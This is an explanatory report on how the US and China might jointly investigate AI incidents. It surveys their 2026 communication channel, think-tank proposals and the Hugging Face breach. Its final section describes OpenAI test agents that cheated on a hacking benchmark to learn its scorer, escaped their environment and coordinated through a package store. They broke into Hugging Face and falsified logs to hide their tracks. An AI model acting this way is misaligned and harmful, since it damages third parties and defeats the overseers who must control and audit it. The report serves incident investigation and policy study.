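# Pre-agreed joint fact-finding protocols for AI incidents between rival states

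## What joint fact-finding is, and what Washington and Beijing have agreed

A joint fact-finding protocol is an agreement two states make in advance on how they will investigate an AI incident together. It lists what each will show the other (logs, access to the model, computing records, experts to question), sets dates for doing so, and specifies what happens if they disagree. An AI incident here is an event in which an AI system's malfunction, misuse, compromise or unexpected behaviour causes serious harm or nearly does. No public document contains such a protocol between the United States and China. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to something smaller, a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

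The case for a protocol is that the evidence about an AI incident can be split between rival states. Suppose an AI system in a Virginia data centre breaks into the network of a hospital in Chengdu, forcing it to turn patients away. Engineers in Chengdu can see the addresses the traffic came from, the commands that ran on their machines and any files the intruder left. They cannot see who started the system or what instruction it had. An American company may have been testing a model that strayed beyond its task, a criminal may have used a stolen account, or an American intelligence agency may have ordered an attack. Any of these could leave the same commands on the hospital server, and the records needed to tell them apart are in Virginia, held by the people China suspects. The United States would face the same problem if the intrusion came from China.

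Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told the US broadcaster VOA that Washington and Beijing would probably concentrate on incidents that badly hurt people or the economy. His example was a hospital forced to close by a cyberattack that an AI system had launched by accident. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has warned that amid deep mistrust, a state could easily misread an AI-enabled cyber incident as intentional escalation. The victim also cannot always trust its own logs. When AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026, they tried to hide their tracks by falsifying logs.

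### What an AI agent leaves behind

An AI agent is a program that lets a language model act on other computers. Once someone gives the agent a task, the model generates the next step as text, such as a command. The surrounding software runs the command and returns the result to the model. This loop repeats, sometimes for hours, until the task ends or something stops it. One operator can run hundreds of copies at once.

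The transcript is the record of one such run: the agent's instructions, reasoning, actions and their results. It would probably be the most informative item for the engineers in Chengdu, because it contains the instruction that started the run. An accident becomes much more plausible if the agent was told to look for flaws in a practice network and strayed from there onto the open internet, and much less plausible if the instruction named the hospital. But the developer (the company or laboratory that built or ran the system) usually holds the transcript and could edit or delete it. Sharing it may also expose customers' data and the company's methods. And when someone downloads a model and runs it on private hardware, the company that trained it has no transcript.

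Model weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer, so companies and governments guard them closely. Investigators seldom need a copy of the weights. If they want to give the model the same task again and watch what it does, they can do that while the weights stay on the developer's machines.

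A compute record shows which chips ran which job, when and for how long. It doesn't show an agent's instructions, but investigators can use it to check whether the developer's transcripts are complete. If the chips ran agents for six hours and the developer produces transcripts for only two, four hours are unaccounted for.

### Notification, consultation, fact-finding and attribution

Some commentators have likened the September channel to the Cold War "red telephone", according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The comparison conflates four acts that require very different amounts of disclosure.

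Notification means telling the other state that an incident has occurred, roughly when, and perhaps which systems are at risk, without sharing the evidence. A government can do this only if it knows about the incident, and private companies run most of the systems in question. Paul Triolo, a China and technology specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents to them, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling the other side.

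In a consultation, officials exchange accounts of an incident and discuss what to do. Each state decides how much to reveal about what happened and what it intends. The American government could tell China that a company's test had gone wrong, and China would have no means of checking. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* recommends a standing forum, which would be useful for making consultation regular but would not by itself give anyone access to a server.

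Joint fact-finding is an inquiry into what happened, which both states run or at least accept. The requesting state is usually the one that suffered the harm. The responding state, whose territory, companies or agencies hold the evidence, must provide transcripts, compute records, some form of access to the model, and engineers who can answer questions. The inquiry produces technical findings about what a system did, when, and through which machines. In the Chengdu case, the findings might be that one agent ran under a certain customer account from 02:10 to 05:40, that its instructions did not mention the hospital, and that it reached the hospital through an unpatched server. The inquiry does not decide who is to blame or who should pay.

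Attribution is a judgement that a named person, company or state is responsible for an act. A government can reach that judgement alone, from its own intelligence, and reveal only the conclusion. To convince others, it has to show some evidence, which may expose how it collected that evidence. Technical findings inform attribution but do not settle it. For example, investigators may establish that a customer account belonged to a particular firm and still not know whether the firm was acting for a ministry.

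In comments to VOA, Melanie Sisson of Brookings distinguished accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. This is a sensible guide to how a government should respond, but on the first day nobody in the harmed state knows which kind of incident it is facing. Unlike joint fact-finding, notification and consultation can supply only the other government's word.

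### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Washington and Beijing first agreed to hold formal talks on AI in November 2023, when Xi Jinping and Joe Biden met at Woodside, south of San Francisco. According to the Los Angeles Times, Xi and his foreign minister already seemed convinced that the two governments needed an emergency channel for AI. The talks took place in Geneva in May 2024 and disappointed the Americans who attended. Four participants told the newspaper that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to US export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security advisor, said that Chinese officials tend to see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap".

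The choice of delegates did not help the talks. Officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the pairing of American technical experts with Chinese political and foreign-policy officials a "mismatch". Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* attributes the mismatch to different purposes: China seemed to treat the talks as one pillar of a steadier relationship, somewhat as it had treated climate talks, while the United States treated them as specialised risk management.

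A Chinese press release of August 2024 pointed to a second round of talks, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*. Next, in Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times describes this as an accord to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. That is broader than the wording Asia Society reports, under which a human could make the final decision while AI is used in the warning systems that inform it. On either reading, it is a statement of principle that a state can affirm without showing the other anything. The Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington.

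Interest revived in the spring of 2026. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that shared alarm over Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic with strong hacking abilities, had prompted quiet discussions about an emergency channel before Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May. After the visit, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun announced in a statement on the government site gov.cn that the two leaders had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May that the talks would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors. Quartz (2026) reported in July that China now wanted technical engagement rather than political talks.

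China's commerce ministry, in a statement reproduced in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, placed the AI dialogue under the economic and trade consultation mechanism, with Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent as the lead officials. The ministry added that the two had already held a first session, during or around the trade consultations of 20 to 23 September in New York and Washington. This arrangement makes the officials who handle tariffs responsible for AI incidents too, and on the American side it also places the incidents close to the dispute over chips. It may give the channel senior attention, but it also makes it easier for either government to exchange cooperation on an incident for something else.

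Xi's state visit to Washington followed. The two governments published separate accounts of the results on 25 and 26 September, and their passages on AI closely match. The American account is the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), whose AI passage appears in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese account is in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

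| | American text, from The Korea Times | Chinese text, from Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| The talks | "established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "agree on the establishment of the China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Their subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next session | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

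"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for artificial intelligence in general. The White House reported that the two sides had agreed to use the term, but Mint's *US-China AI hotline* quotes a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson as saying only that China "respects the US side's wording". The difference is probably one of style. Still, in ordinary technical usage superintelligence means a system far more capable than any human, so a government that wanted to avoid the channel could argue that a misbehaving scheduling agent does not qualify. A shared definition would be an easy way to rule out that argument.

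Bessent described the channel in a little more detail on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he spoke of a direct channel for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents, and of a dialogue that would "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. These measures amount to notification and some consultation. The two countries were apparently still establishing the channel, according to his remarks in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, the Russian state news agency.

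Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips. Xi called for closer communication and coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent was more specific on CNBC, saying the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). VOA noted that no written statement after the talks included that understanding. The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi were going to do "some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) gives no further detail on what the guardrails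 would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

It is unclear whether the AI dialogue session promised for November took place. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said it would advance the dialogue, but in their reported remarks the leaders did not name a contact point for the channel or an event that would trigger its use.

### What the public texts leave out

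Each September text devotes one sentence to the channel. Neither defines "incident", so a government cannot tell from them whether the term covers a near miss, a break-in that did no damage, or a failure inside one country that might later spread. Berkowitz also noted, the morning after the fact sheet appeared, that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what kind of notice each side would give.

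The military arrangements are separate and equally short on detail. According to Xinhua, the two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". If a military AI system caused the harm, it is unclear from the published texts whether the call should go through the trade officials' channel or the military one.

The texts contain no rules on evidence. They create no duty to preserve transcripts or compute records after an incident or to hand them over, and they do not mention the companies that hold most of these records. Trump's remarks on the day after the summit suggest how hard such a duty would be to obtain. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He was talking about technology in general, not incident records, but a fact-finding duty would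 require an American laboratory to open something to Chinese experts, and opponents of the duty would surely quote him. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that the relationship can bear, VOA reported. Triolo was more hopeful that an incident channel could stay useful in tense periods, but he said this would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information, which the texts also do not cover.

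The only deadline in either text is for the next session of the dialogue. Neither text sets a deadline for opening the channel, sending notice after an incident or answering a question, and neither includes a procedure for handling disagreements. In the Chengdu case, the Chinese government could ask what had happened, and the American government could reply after a month that it had been an accident and decline to elaborate. Neither would have violated anything the two governments published in September.

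## What has been proposed

Researchers in both countries have proposed more than the two governments agreed to in September, but most of their proposals also go no further than notification. The closest to joint fact-finding is a plan from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, for officials from both sides to review an incident together once it is over. A paper led by researchers in Beijing and Cambridge calls for joint investigation and evidence collection, but for cases where the two governments are working together against criminals.

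### The IAPS dialogue

Godek and Elmgren set out the IAPS plan, a standing US–China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue. The two governments would agree on definitions and categories for AI risks and incidents, and would routinely share information about risks, incidents and their own domestic rules. They would also agree on how to notify each other of an incident, and would consult and review it afterward.

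Godek and Elmgren propose a coordinating group to oversee civilian and military subgroups of technical officials, company representatives and cybersecurity specialists. The US and Chinese governments would build this structure in phases. Incidents involving military AI in the physical world, such as an autonomous drone hitting a ship, would go through existing defence channels. Godek and Elmgren adapt the structure from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two armed forces discuss safety at sea. They conclude from such precedents that Washington and Beijing can keep a dialogue going if meetings are regular, the scope stays narrow and both sides benefit.

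Only the last function comes near fact-finding, and how near depends on what "review" means. In the Chengdu case, Chinese engineers might read the agent's transcripts with the developer's staff present, or an American official might read out the conclusions of an internal investigation and take a few questions. IAPS's published summary allows either. It does not list any records that a state would have to produce or set a deadline for producing them. It does involve companies, which the September texts do not.

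### A voluntary channel

After the May summit in Beijing, Elmgren and his colleague Clarissa Koh previewed IAPS research on a lighter mechanism. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, they proposed a voluntary, dedicated line for urgent AI incidents that would be used only for communication.

The existing crisis lines between the United States and China have drawn practical complaints. Calls on the Defense Telephone Link between the two militaries require 48 hours' notice, which is far too slow if an AI agent is still moving through a hospital network. The people who staff the lines lack the expertise to judge what they are told. Calls also tend to go unanswered in a crisis, as they did on the Beijing–Washington hotline after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after an American and a Chinese aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001.

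Elmgren and Koh propose housing the channel in civilian agencies and keeping it in use between emergencies. Under one option, the US State Department would work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's main point of contact with AI developers. China's foreign ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's lead AI regulator. The regulator could pass a message to technical staff without first sending it up the political chain. The two governments instead put trade officials in charge.

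Their definition of an incident is narrower than the one used here. A malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour counts only if it threatens people's lives or property and calls for an "urgent large-scale response". Gradual problems, such as a model whose performance declines over months, do not count. It might also exclude the Chengdu case, because a government that preferred not to talk could argue that one hospital turning patients away does not need a large-scale response, even though it endangers lives.

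A state using the channel would share "factual, technical incident information" and nothing more specific. Elmgren and Koh suggest that the two sides build a standard notification form from existing templates, such as the OECD's common reporting framework for AI incidents. They avoid calling the channel "reporting" because the word sounds like regulation. Such a form would be useful on the first day, when the harmed state needs to know what to disconnect. The government that filled in the form would keep the underlying evidence.

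### When the suspect is a state

Elmgren and Koh would keep attribution, intelligence exchange and wider disputes about AI governance out of the channel. They also write that "clearly adversarial, state-attributed incidents should be handled through other mechanisms", which they do not name. The channel would deal with dangers both countries share, such as misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions, loss of control and theft by third parties.

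The reasons mostly concern what the two governments would accept. The older lines went unused when relations soured, and the same would presumably happen to a line that carried accusations. Elmgren and Koh also expect American officials to worry that China will demand concessions for taking part, as it has with earlier mechanisms. Their main safeguard is that both governments should feel roughly equally exposed, so that neither gains by threatening to cut off the channel. They see signs of this in Washington's reaction to Anthropic's Mythos model and in China's 2025 emergency response plan, which lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

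This argument is stronger for setting up the channel than for using it after an accusation. Before an incident, the two countries have similar interests because either could turn out to be the victim. Their interests diverge once one has a damaged hospital and the other has the transcripts.

Suppose Beijing suspects that an American intelligence agency ordered the Chengdu intrusion. If it says so, the incident arguably no longer belongs in the channel, but if it keeps quiet to stay in the channel, it receives a voluntary report from the government it suspects. The word "clearly" does not help much, since the harmed state cannot yet tell an attack from an accident. American officials could also decline to say which customer account started the agent, arguing that the answer would point to a culprit. But the identity of that account is a matter of record, and investigators would need it to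 establish what happened.

In a 2015 agreement that depended on intent, the United States and China each promised not to conduct or "knowingly support" hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* describes the deal as short-lived and unenforceable, and says neither side trusts the other to judge intent.

A protocol could leave out that judgement and still accept the incident, so that investigators would produce technical findings whoever was under suspicion. One objection is that a state that had ordered the attack would refuse to open its records, and a state that had not might also refuse, to protect unrelated secrets. Elmgren and Koh's narrower scope avoids this problem. That seems a reasonable trade-off for a channel the two governments could open soon, but it leaves the most dangerous kind of dispute without an agreed way to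 examine the evidence.

### Hotlines, contact points and a written report

Proposals to adapt Cold War crisis arrangements to AI predate the current talks. In 2021 the American defence scholars Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an International Autonomous Incidents Agreement for military systems, modelled on the 1972 US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. Shortly after the Geneva meeting of May 2024, Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, drew on two other US–Soviet agreements, the 1963 Hotline Agreement and the 1971 Accidents Measures Agreement. His hotline would cover both civilian and military AI, but each state would share only what its official chose to say on the phone. The two governments could get the same result by agreeing to discuss AI incidents on their existing lines. Ruhl argued in Lawfare that this would let them make progress without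 immediately addressing export controls.

A Chinese proposal published three weeks before Xi's visit to Washington is similar in reach. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), by Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua CISS, recommends that the relevant agencies on each side begin by naming emergency contact points, which could later grow into a fuller crisis mechanism. It lists the events that the two governments should be able to discuss: major safety incidents, unexpected behaviour by frontier models, significant AI-enabled cyber events, large failures affecting critical infrastructure, and newly found vulnerabilities. Chengdu would fit more than one of these categories. The list has no thresholds, and the proposal does not ask either state to show evidence.

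Xiao's more useful contribution to fact-finding is her description of an "expertise-authority gap", in which companies, universities and specialist groups know the most about frontier AI, while governments have the authority to manage a crisis. Asia Society found much the same problem inside the American government, where several agencies have some relevant capacity but none is clearly responsible for both evaluating models and talking with a rival about risk. A contact point would be of limited use if the person staffing it could not interpret a transcript.

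Xiao also wants a joint technical working group that meets regularly, and safe venues, online or in third countries, where researchers can disagree without putting future travel or their employers at risk. She had ordinary professional exchanges in mind, but an engineer who had to explain to foreign investigators why her company's AI agent broke into a hospital's systems would need this protection far more.

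The most precise reporting rules come from an unsigned and undated memo, *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*. Governments would report an incident within 48 hours if an AI system killed or seriously harmed more than one person, caused losses of more than $200,000, or seriously breached or disrupted critical infrastructure for over an hour. The report would include a model card (a short description of a model and its known limits) and describe the failure, whether it had been contained, its impact and the planned follow-up. A joint working group of developers from both countries would review the reports. The system would be voluntary and confidential, with no penalties.

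Under these rules, the Chengdu intrusion would probably have to be reported after an hour, but it isn't clear by which government. China would know how much harm the agent had done but wouldn't have the model card, while the American developer would have the card but might not know that anyone had been hurt. The $200,000 threshold would also catch many ordinary business losses, yet an agent that reached the controls of a power station and stopped there might not trigger a report. Reviewers would see more than they would under a hotline, but they would still be reading one side's summary, which they couldn't check without the transcripts.

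### Exchange without bargaining

In a July 2026 Brookings commentary, Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander argued for lower expectations of the dialogue. They rejected Chris McGuire's proposal that it should produce limits on either country's AI. They also thought it too early for Paul Triolo's suggested "crisis management mechanism", in which the governments would define red lines for matters such as AI-enabled cyber operations and model theft. They preferred regular meetings where government experts would compare their methods for testing models and reducing risks, "perhaps with a commitment to reach out" between meetings if something urgent happened.

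Their central principle, which comes from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, is that the two countries should act in parallel. Each would share what it knows and adopt safety measures for its own reasons, without requiring a concession from the other. They offer the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons as a model, since neither country's policy depended on the other's.

Parallel action suits the exchange of testing methods, where each country gains from what it learns and can act on it alone. After an incident, one state holds evidence that the other needs. That state gains little from opening its records unless it expects the other to do the same when it is the victim, and such an expectation is a bargain even if the two governments don't call it one. MacCarthy and Schonander do allow for red lines and release restrictions once confidence has grown, but an incident might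 happen before then.

Their caution has a technical basis as well as a political one. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) points out that a test of whether an AI system can help with offensive hacking could also help someone train a system to hack. In a few cases, research into how models work internally has led to more efficient designs, which would benefit Chinese developers who are short of computing power. An inquiry would raise the same problem. To find out why the agent attacked the hospital, investigators might rebuild the task and rerun the model on it. The rebuilt task could also be used to train a system to hack, so American officials would have reason not to let Chinese experts take a copy home.

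*Contingency Frameworks for Future U.S.-China Cooperation on AI Assurance and Security* (2026), a RAND paper summarised on the discussion site Society Speaks, assumes that the United States benefits from keeping its options for later engagement with China open, and proposes five lines of effort for doing so. Its aim is to prepare for cooperation that may not happen, which is more modest than drafting the terms of an inquiry.

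Some Chinese scholars put more weight on reciprocity than the Brookings authors do. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, quoted in *China US launch AI dialogue*, called for mutual exchange on incident reporting, model evaluation and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). She added that China would not accept "being folded passively into" assessment or compliance frameworks defined by the United States alone. A protocol written in Washington would therefore face Chinese objections even if its terms were fair, so the two sides would probably have to draft the definitions and forms together.

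### Joint investigation, but of criminals

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a paper for the World Internet Conference, contains the strongest language on evidence, a recommendation to "standardize information sharing, joint investigation, and evidence collection". Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the work, with contributors from Chinese companies including Alibaba Cloud and Tencent.

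In context, this is a proposal for police cooperation. It appears under cross-border law enforcement against the misuse of AI and is modelled on the Budapest Convention, a treaty that helps police forces obtain electronic evidence from one another. Such rules would help if a criminal gang had hijacked an American customer's account to attack the Chengdu hospital. American police could preserve the account records and send them to China, and both governments would want the gang caught. The rules would help much less if China suspected the American government itself, because that government would then decide which records to preserve.

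Zeng and colleagues also cover parts of a protocol that most other proposals omit. They recommend mediation and arbitration to give governments, companies and researchers "binding channels" for settling disputes, with the World Trade Organization as a precedent. For extreme risks, they want countries to be able to coordinate quickly to halt a model's deployment or suspend dangerous experiments. They note that aviation and shipping bodies investigate accidents, which is a closer parallel to fact-finding than police work, but their recommendations borrow those industries' reporting systems and technical standards, not their investigations.

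All of this would be part of a framework centred on the United Nations. Elmgren and Koh prefer a bilateral arrangement because the United States and China lead in frontier AI, and because a larger group is harder to coordinate and has more competing agendas. Their argument seems right for the first days of an incident. A wider body might still be useful later if the two governments disagreed about the findings and needed someone else to review them.

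### Unofficial talks

According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, experts from the two countries have met since 2019 in an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security run by Brookings and Tsinghua CISS, and these meetings helped prepare for the Geneva talks. They also led to a report on the risks from non-state actors, which Brookings published this year.

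China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* says the dialogue's most tangible output is a glossary that sets American and Chinese definitions of AI terms side by side. The participants published it in August 2024 and updated it in January 2026. It does not bring the two countries' policies closer together, but it has survived political changes, which China Focus attributes to its usefulness to each side at home. Parts of a protocol might be useful in the same way. For example, a rule that developers must keep agent transcripts for a year would help American investigators look into domestic accidents, so Washington could adopt it without making a concession to China.

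The International Dialogues on AI Safety, convened by the Safe AI Forum, take a more technical approach. There have also been one-off visits. In spring 2026, Elmgren travelled to China with Steven Kelly of the Institute for Security and Technology and Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network to discuss loss of control, meaning AI systems that escape human direction. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) reports that they found a basis for structured dialogue. After the September summit, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argued for regular talks. Unofficial groups could also test a protocol on an invented incident, so that engineers from both countries could learn what they would need to see without exposing real records.

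### What nobody has specified

The table shows what the main proposals specify for each part of a protocol, with a dash where a text specifies nothing. The only deadline is for a first report, and no text sets one for producing the evidence behind it. Zeng and colleagues want companies to share information about how they allocate computing power, as part of an early-warning system, but no proposal calls for a record of the jobs that ran during an incident. None gives the harmed state's experts a way to question the model afterwards, or specifies what happens if the responding state refuses to produce a transcript.

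| | Godek and Elmgren (summary) | Elmgren and Koh | Unsigned memo | Xiao | Brookings | Zeng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Definitions still to be agreed | Danger to life or property that needs an urgent, large-scale response | Numerical thresholds for casualties, losses and disruption | Types of major incident, without thresholds | An urgent or extraordinary development | AI misuse; catastrophic risk |
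| Logs | — | Technical information, not itemised | Written summary only | — | — | Electronic evidence, not itemised |
| Model access | — | — | Model card only | — | — | Routine joint tests, not tied to an incident |
| Compute records | — | — | — | — | — | Allocation of computing power, for early warning |
| Experts | Officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists | CAISI and the Cyberspace Administration of China, as one option | Developers from both countries | Regular technical working group | Government experts | — |
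| Deadlines | — | — | 48 hours for the first report | — | — | — |
| Disputes | — | — | — | — | — | Binding mediation and arbitration |

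## What investigators needed in the Hugging Face case

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The public record of how outsiders investigated this incident is fuller than for any other AI incident. The investigators also had unusually good conditions, because the developer and the victim were cooperating, no government was accusing another, and OpenAI invited them onto its premises. Chinese engineers looking into the Chengdu case would find it even harder to get anything that these investigators failed to get.

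### From the attack to the reports

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a piece of software through a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden string as proof. The company had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking to measure what the models could do without them. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets cannot be broken in the intended way. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and found one another through an internal store of software packages. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories,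 according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Hugging Face dates the intrusion to 9–13 July and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the attack that day, apparently unaware of having caused it. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs what came next from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. On 19 July, OpenAI began investigating a break-in on its own network and found Hugging Face credentials that its agents had used. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the intruder had used them, which is how OpenAI learned that the intruder was its own software.

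OpenAI (2026) announced this on 21 July. On 29 July it agreed terms for an outside investigation with METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. OpenAI and the investigators published separate reports on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack ended.

For a week after the attack, OpenAI did not know it was responsible. If the victim had been a hospital in Chengdu and Beijing had asked Washington about it on 14 July, American officials could have questioned OpenAI in good faith and passed on a sincere denial. A false denial in the first days is therefore weak evidence of a cover-up.

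OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that it had warnings. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package store to pass messages. The on-call team advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had knocked the store offline, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI repaired the store and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The agents set up a new message board the next day.

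### What Hugging Face could work out alone

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) before anyone had linked the attack to OpenAI. *Security incident disclosure* explains that the intruder got in through a malicious dataset, collected credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. From more than 17,000 recorded events, Hugging Face concluded that the attacker was an autonomous system of AI agents. It could not tell which model powered the agents, or whether that model was a commercial service with its safeguards bypassed or one that anyone can download. The disclosure gave no motive. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement.

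A later and fuller reconstruction covers about 17,600 actions. According to the company's explanation, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), Hugging Face recovered the actions from logs that the agents had left in an outside code sandbox, a rented space for running programs, and matched them to its own records. The reconstruction therefore relied partly on evidence from outside the victim's machines. If the sandbox had belonged to a company in a third country, Hugging Face might have needed help from that company or its government.

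The victim's evidence did give some indication of intent. Fortune (2026) reported that Adrien Carreira, who worked on the reconstruction, said that whenever the agents issued a destructive command to Hugging Face's cloud systems, they used a setting that only simulates the result. This looks more like exploration than sabotage. Once Hugging Face knew about ExploitGym, it also inferred that the agents had been trying to steal the test's solutions.

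That inference was close but apparently not quite right. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. They had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It judged that about 60% mainly wanted to understand the scorer and about 30% mainly wanted solutions or other agents' work, though the investigators had no time to check these labels closely. The difference hardly matters for Hugging Face, but between rival states, a victim that has to infer motive from its own logs could make a much more harmful mistake.

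Some victims have nothing to contribute to an inquiry. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had got into the systems of three outside organisations during misconfigured hacking tests. The two it had managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions.

### Six days at OpenAI

The agreement of 29 July limited the investigators to seven questions. Six were about which models took part, what instructions they had, the order of events, how the agents reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, about whether the test's design had contributed. It also set the period to be investigated, 26 June to 13 July. METR took no fee, but the investigators accepted credits for OpenAI's models and used roughly $400,000 worth.

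Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood expected to spend two days on site. They began with about 80 transcripts and a partial copy of the message board. When they asked for more, OpenAI gave them about 200 further transcripts and, late on the final day, the full board. They wrote in their first draft that they could not draw confident conclusions. OpenAI invited them back for two days on 5 August and another two on 15 August. Over the three visits they spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, partly to learn how the company had assembled the datasets.

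The investigators also tested whether the transcripts were complete. Each message on the board must have been written by an agent, so they picked messages at random and looked for the transcripts in which agents wrote them. On the second visit, they found transcripts for only three of 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI had selected the transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, and this search missed most of the agents involved.

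For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule and supplied every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that contained a reference to the main message board, bringing the total to about 1,300. The investigators sampled another 100 messages and traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and six more to a likely author. They concluded that they now had a little over 90% of the activity on the board. The larger set also changed their findings, since they learned only on this visit that agents had falsified some records.

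There is no sign that OpenAI meant to mislead anyone with the smaller set. But a state that promised to hand over "the transcripts" could keep its promise by providing a similar set that left out most of what happened. A protocol would need a rule for selecting transcripts and a second record to check them against. At OpenAI, the agents' messages served as that second record. An agent working alone would leave no such messages, so investigators would have to rely on compute records, which do not appear among the data the OpenAI inquiry used.

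### What they did not get

On 28 July, the day before the agreement, METR published a list of what a thorough inquiry needs. The table compares that list, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises it, with what OpenAI provided.

| What METR wanted | What it got |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour | No access to the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents; access to GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for the rest |
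| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning, most of them on the third visit |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | None |
| For the deepest inquiries, experiments that remove parts of the training data to see what changes | None |

The missing model was an internal research system that OpenAI never meant to release. The company said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible way to contain a dangerous system, but it also put the most important evidence out of the investigators' reach.

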